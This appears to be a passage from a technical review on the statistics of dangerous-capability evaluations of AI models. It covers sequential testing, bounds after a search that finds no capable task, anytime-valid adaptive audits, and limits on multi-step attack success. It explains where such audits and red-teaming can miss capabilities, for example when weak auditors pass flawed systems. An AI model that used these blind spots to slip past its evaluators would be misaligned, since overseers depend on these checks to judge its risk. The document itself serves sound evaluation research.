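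One experiment examined what happens when testing stops as soon as the interval is five percentage points wide. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, updated its grouping of the questions using the same results that determined its intervals. Its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. On three standard benchmarks, CELEUS reached the required width with 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than a basic e-process with uniform sampling:

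| Benchmark | Basic e-process | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 5,840 |

These savings come from marking fewer answers, because the model under test answers every question before CELEUS chooses which answers to check. They are useful when human judgement is the main expense. In a simulated network attack, running the model may cost far more than checking whether it reached the goal, so the same design would save little.

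CELEUS also estimates an average, so, like optstop, it can give a precise result while the highest success rate is still very uncertain. An evaluator could run a separate e-process for each task and divide the error probability among them, but this would be the simultaneous method described above. As with PULSE, the predictions would no longer help with repeated attempts at a single task.

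## What a search that finds no capable task can support

When a search ends without finding a capable task, the evaluator needs to know how high the true maximum could still be. On a fixed list, that limit depends on the task with the weakest evidence against it. If every attempt failed, this is the task with the fewest attempts.

### The least-tested task sets the bound

Suppose an evaluator runs sequential halving on the usual 20 tasks and the model fails all 398 attempts. Every elimination is then a random choice among tied tasks, and the final record looks like this:

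| Tasks | Failures per task | 95% upper bound on each success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dropped in round 1 | 4 | 52.7% |
| 5 dropped in round 2 | 12 | 22.1% |
| 2 dropped in round 3 | 28 | 10.1% |
| 1 dropped in round 4 | 54 | 5.4% |
| 2 finalists | 94 | 3.1% |

The evaluator can conclude only that the highest true success rate on any task is below 52.7%. A thousand more failures on the finalists wouldn't lower that bound. Splitting the attempts equally gives every task 20 failures, which lowers the bound to 13.9%.

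Adaptive sampling usually invalidates ordinary confidence bounds, but not the upper bound on the success rate of a task with no successes. A 95% bound can fall below that task's true rate only if the task begins with a run of failures that had at most a 5% chance of happening, however the evaluator decides when to stop. Once a task has had a success, the evaluator needs a confidence sequence or a number of attempts fixed in advance.

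A claim about the whole list needs no correction for the number of tasks, because every task has to pass its own test. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), on experiments with several outcomes, notes that such tests are usually stricter than they need to be. If the model's success rate on one task is exactly 10%, it fails 29 times in a row with probability 4.7%. If two independent tasks have that rate, it fails 29 times on both with probability 0.2%. The risk of a false claim reaches the full 5% only when a single task is capable.

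A claim about only the tasks with no successes must be corrected for all 20 tasks on the list. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* warns that correcting for only the tasks with no successes makes the bound too low, because the results determined which tasks those were.

### A three-part design for 400 attempts

Ruling out a 10% success rate takes 29 straight failures on each task, or 580 attempts for the whole list, so 400 attempts can't support the inability claim, however the evaluator allocates them. The evaluator can still try to find a capable task, prove that it is capable, and put a bound on how badly the search could have missed one.

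A design with these aims has three parts. Every task gets a minimum number of attempts, an adaptive search then picks a leader, and the evaluator makes fresh attempts on that leader. The example in the previous section had this form. The table compares it with two simpler designs:

| Design | Chance of showing that the 20% task exceeds 10% | Upper bound for a task dropped with no successes |
|---|---|---|
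| 20 attempts on every task | 9% | 13.9% |
| 15 on every task, then 100 fresh attempts on the leader | 64% | 18.1% |
| 10 on every task, 100 shared by five finalists, then 100 fresh attempts | about 72% | 25.9% |

The 9% for equal allocation is the figure calculated earlier, with the correction for choosing among 20 tasks. Most of the improvement comes from the fresh attempts. The adaptive search adds about eight percentage points but raises the bound on the dropped tasks by about as much, so an evaluator who cares equally about both results might reasonably omit the adaptive search.

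The evaluator can also plan for a model that never succeeds. If all 200 first-stage attempts fail, no task is ahead of the others, so the evaluator can divide the remaining 200 attempts equally among all the tasks. If those fail too, every task has 20 failures and the bound is 13.9%, the same as under equal allocation.

However, even a weak model is unlikely to fail every attempt. If all 20 tasks have a true success rate of 1%, the chance that 400 attempts all fail is 1.8%. Under equal allocation, there is a 69% chance that at least one task has one success in its 20 attempts and none has more, which gives an upper bound of 21.6%. There is a 29% chance that some task has two or more successes, which gives a bound of at least 28.3%. So equal allocation will usually support a claim of "below 22%" at best, which is not much stronger than the 25.9% bound for tasks dropped after ten failures.

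An evaluator who needs a 10% bound could shorten the list before testing. Testing 13 tasks with 29 attempts each takes 377 attempts. The resulting bound would not cover the seven tasks left out.

### An audit with two opposed hypotheses

If the budget is too small to rule out every task, the evaluator might instead argue that a good search would have found a capable task if there were one. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (May 2026), Zhou, Vossler and colleagues worked out what such an argument requires. They study audits that look for a failure mode, meaning a kind of input that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which a system's average score falls below a threshold q. The auditor may choose each test case based on earlier results and may stop at any time.

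They set up two hypotheses for the audit to test:

- **The model's hypothesis:** no failure mode exists.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** by the time a budget of m cases is spent, this auditor will have started choosing only cases from failure modes, and will continue to do so.

Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that the system is flawed. Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means that the system has passed this particular audit.

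For dangerous capabilities, a high success rate takes the place of a low score. A failure mode becomes a task with a success rate above γ, and the model's hypothesis becomes an inability claim. With 20 equally weighted tasks, each is 5% of the list, the minimum share Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments.

Both hypotheses can be false, because a system may have a failure mode that the auditor never finds. Zhou and colleagues prove that the hypotheses become complements as m grows if the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that it eventually settles on a failure mode whenever one exists. Passing the audit then shows that no failure mode exists. Some bandit methods can meet this condition, as can random sampling combined with a model that learns to predict scores. Sequential halving can't, because it never returns to a task it has dropped.

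They also prove that an audit can't pass a system early. Before case m, any valid test has at most a chance α, the permitted error probability, of passing the system, because an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can have exactly the same record as one who never will. But an audit can fail a system at any time. The two tests can run together without correction because at most one of the hypotheses is true.

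Each test uses an e-process, the running measure of evidence described earlier. The e-process against the model's hypothesis starts with the first case, and the one against the auditor's hypothesis starts only at case m. In the best version of the first e-process, the auditor also learns how large a failure rate to bet on and spreads the stake over bets that start at different times, since finding a failure mode may take a while.

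In the running example, the model can pass the audit even though it has a 20% success rate on one task. Suppose m is 40 and the auditor bets on a success rate of 1% against 10%. From attempt 40 onwards, 32 straight failures are enough to pass, so the whole audit can take 71 attempts, compared with 580 to rule out every task. If the auditor chooses tasks at random, the average success rate is 2.75%, so the evidence grows in the model's favour. The model then passes after about 100 attempts beyond the first 40, on average.

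### What happened when weak auditors tested flawed systems

Zhou and colleagues found this problem in their first experiment, which used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simulated whether a system answered each one correctly. A sound system scored above the 85% threshold in every subject. The flawed systems scored 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% in chemistry, depending on the size of the flaw. The researchers set m to 40, allowed each audit up to 250 questions, and repeated each setting 100 times.

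The adaptive auditor retrained a small ensemble of neural networks after every answer to predict which questions the system would get wrong. It found the flaws much more often than two auditors with fixed strategies, one that sampled equally from known groups of questions and one that used predictions learned from 30 questions before the audit. Both fixed auditors frequently passed flawed systems. The passes were statistically correct for those particular audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the systems were sound. An auditor who knew the flaw's location needed as few as 15 to 25 questions to detect it.

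All the methods passed the sound system at high rates, but the stronger auditors took substantially longer. They kept finding the system's weakest areas, so they needed more evidence to show that those areas were above the threshold. The results were similar with m set to 10 or 70.

The second experiment audited a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, for 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories were below the 83% threshold. Over 40 repetitions of at most 400 comparisons each, the best adaptive version again detected the problem most often and with the fewest labels, apart from an auditor given the list of weak categories in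 advance. The adaptive auditor started without the categories' scores but came to sample the weak ones more, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

These flaws were much easier to find than the capable task in the running example. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions in the first experiment, and even the smallest flaw corresponds to success rates of 23–40% against a threshold of 15%. In the running example, only one task in 20 is capable, and its success rate is 20% against a threshold of 10%. An auditor who already knew which task it was would need about 67 attempts to prove that its success rate is above the threshold.

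How much evidence a search provides when it finds no capable task depends on how good the auditor is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about red-teaming: finding no risks doesn't mean that the risks are low, and results vary with the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available.

Kaur gives a formula for how much a search that finds nothing should change the odds that a model is capable. If the whole search would detect a capable model with probability q₁ and raise a false alarm about an acceptable one with probability q₀, finding nothing multiplies those odds by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In the running example, the three-part design detects the capable task about 72% of the time and would almost never raise a false alarm about a list of weaker tasks, so finding nothing would cut the odds to about 0.28 of what they were. An evaluator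 who began with even odds would still think there was a 22% chance of a capable task.

This calculation assumes a 20% success rate. The design would detect a task with a 12% rate much less often, so finding nothing would be weaker evidence. The evaluator could measure q₁ on a reference model, as Kaur recommends. Each search counts as a single trial, so the evaluator would need to repeat the whole search many times, preferably varying which task is the capable one.

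### Tasks missing from the list

Even a perfect test of 20 tasks doesn't show whether the model can do a twenty-first. An evaluator can draw conclusions about untested tasks only by defining a larger pool and sampling the test tasks from it at random.

Veterinary scientists face the same problem when they must show that a country is free of a disease without testing every animal. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* explains that if every test in a suitable random sample is negative, the disease's prevalence is below a chosen level with known confidence. One positive result doesn't show that the prevalence is above that level. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains that the calculation has to allow for tests that miss infected animals.

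An infected animal corresponds to a capable task, and a task's n attempts together make up one test. A task with a 10% success rate has at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If an evaluator draws s tasks at random from a very large pool and every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the share of capable tasks is

(1 − 0.05^(1/s)) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

With 400 attempts, the result depends on how many tasks they cover:

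| Tasks drawn at random | Attempts per task | Upper bound on the share of capable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 15.8% |
| 40 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 100 | 4 | 8.6% |
| 400 | 1 | 7.5% |

An evaluator who wants to bound the share of capable tasks should try as many tasks as possible once each, if new tasks are easy to make. This bounds the highest success rate poorly, since one failure on a task is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% on it. The share also matters less to an attacker than to a disease inspector, because an attacker needs only one capable task. A bound of 7.5% on a pool of 1,000 tasks still allows up to 75 capable ones.

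A search steered towards promising tasks gives no such bound by itself. *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems* similarly notes that a convenience sample can find a case of animal disease but is unlikely to prove that there are none. Kaur gives an extreme example in which harm occurs only in a region that the tests almost never reach but users almost always do. A clean test record is then compatible with nearly any rate of harm in use. Test cases that an auditor writes have this problem too. Zhou and colleagues say that a pass on them applies to the auditor's own version of the target population.

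Veterinary scientists sometimes deliberately sample high-risk animals. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* says this must be based on documented, quantified risk factors. According to Stevenson, the calculation needs each group's relative risk and share of the population.

Suppose 20% of a pool looks promising, and these tasks are four times as likely as the others to be capable. The share of capable tasks is then 2.5 times as high among the promising tasks as in the whole pool. If an evaluator draws 20 promising tasks at random and the model fails all 20 attempts at each, the upper bound on the share of capable tasks in the whole pool falls from 15.8% to 6.3%. But if promising tasks are actually only a quarter as likely as the others to be capable, the correct bound is 54%. An evaluator would need results from many earlier models to know which case applies.

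A safer approach is to keep a random sample separate from the search. Lawyers have a similar problem when they look for relevant documents in a large collection using software that learns from the documents already reviewed. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) distinguishes rules of thumb for ending such a search, such as stopping when new finds become rare, from certification rules, which use a random sample to give a statistical guarantee.

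Even a random sample can mislead if the evaluator keeps checking it and stops at the first good result. In one example, reviewers want to find half of the relevant documents in a very large collection, and they stop once they have found half of a random sample of ten relevant ones. On average, they will have found only 45% of the relevant documents. An evaluator could avoid this by fixing the size of the random sample of tasks and using it only for the final report.

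Correcting the search results afterwards is harder. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) discusses programs that look for bugs by building on inputs that have already given interesting results. It suggests adapting a method from ecology that, like the inverse-probability estimate described earlier, gives more weight to observations that were less likely to be selected. Weighting cannot correct for tasks that had no chance of being selected.

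Sometimes the evaluator can't define the pool but can observe which methods work. Suppose an agent attacks the same network 100 times and the evaluator records every method that succeeds. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* gives an upper bound of ln(M/α)/n on the success rate of any method that has not yet worked, where M is the number of possible methods and n is the number of runs. With 100 runs and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the bound is 6.0% for 20 methods and 9.9% for 1,000. If the number of methods is unlimited, no useful bound can depend on the number of runs alone, so the paper's bounds for that case also use the pattern of successes observed so far.

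### Certifying multi-step tasks from failures alone

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, whose limits on milestone attempts appeared earlier, also prove a general bound. Their agent must pass k milestones in order, with success rates p₁ to p_k, and has B attempts at individual milestones. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

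The agent needs k successes in a row, and in B attempts such a run can end at only B − k + 1 points. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the successes can fall on any k of the B attempts, so the number of ways to choose k attempts from B replaces B − k + 1.

Suppose a model fails ten times at each of four milestones. With 97.5% confidence, the product of the four success rates is largest when each is 8.8%, which makes it about 0.006%. Their table shows how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%:

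| Failures at each of four milestones | Limit if failures erase all progress | Limit if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

The middle column uses the simple formula. A computer-assisted calculation raises the limit for ten failures from 169 to the 185 given earlier. Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the possible success rate at each milestone, which cuts the product of four rates by a factor of about 16 and raises the limit in the middle column by about as much. When the agent keeps its progress, the limit only roughly doubles. These results hold only if the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance and certifies nothing if any attempt succeeds.

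Adaptive allocation hardly helps when every attempt fails, because the evaluator learns nothing that would justify changing the plan. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for a model that always fails on a task with k milestones, the best valid adaptive method saves fewer than k attempts compared with the best fixed plan. On a four-milestone task, that is at most three attempts.

The earlier assumption that the agent does no better in real use than in the test has to hold at each milestone, whatever happened at the previous ones. A limit on its average chance of passing each milestone isn't enough. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of starting a campaign with the right approach, in which case it passes every milestone, and otherwise it passes none. If each milestone were tested separately from a fresh start, the agent would pass each one 10% of the time. Multiplying the rates for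 two milestones gives a 1% chance of passing both, but in a real campaign the agent passes both 10% of the time.
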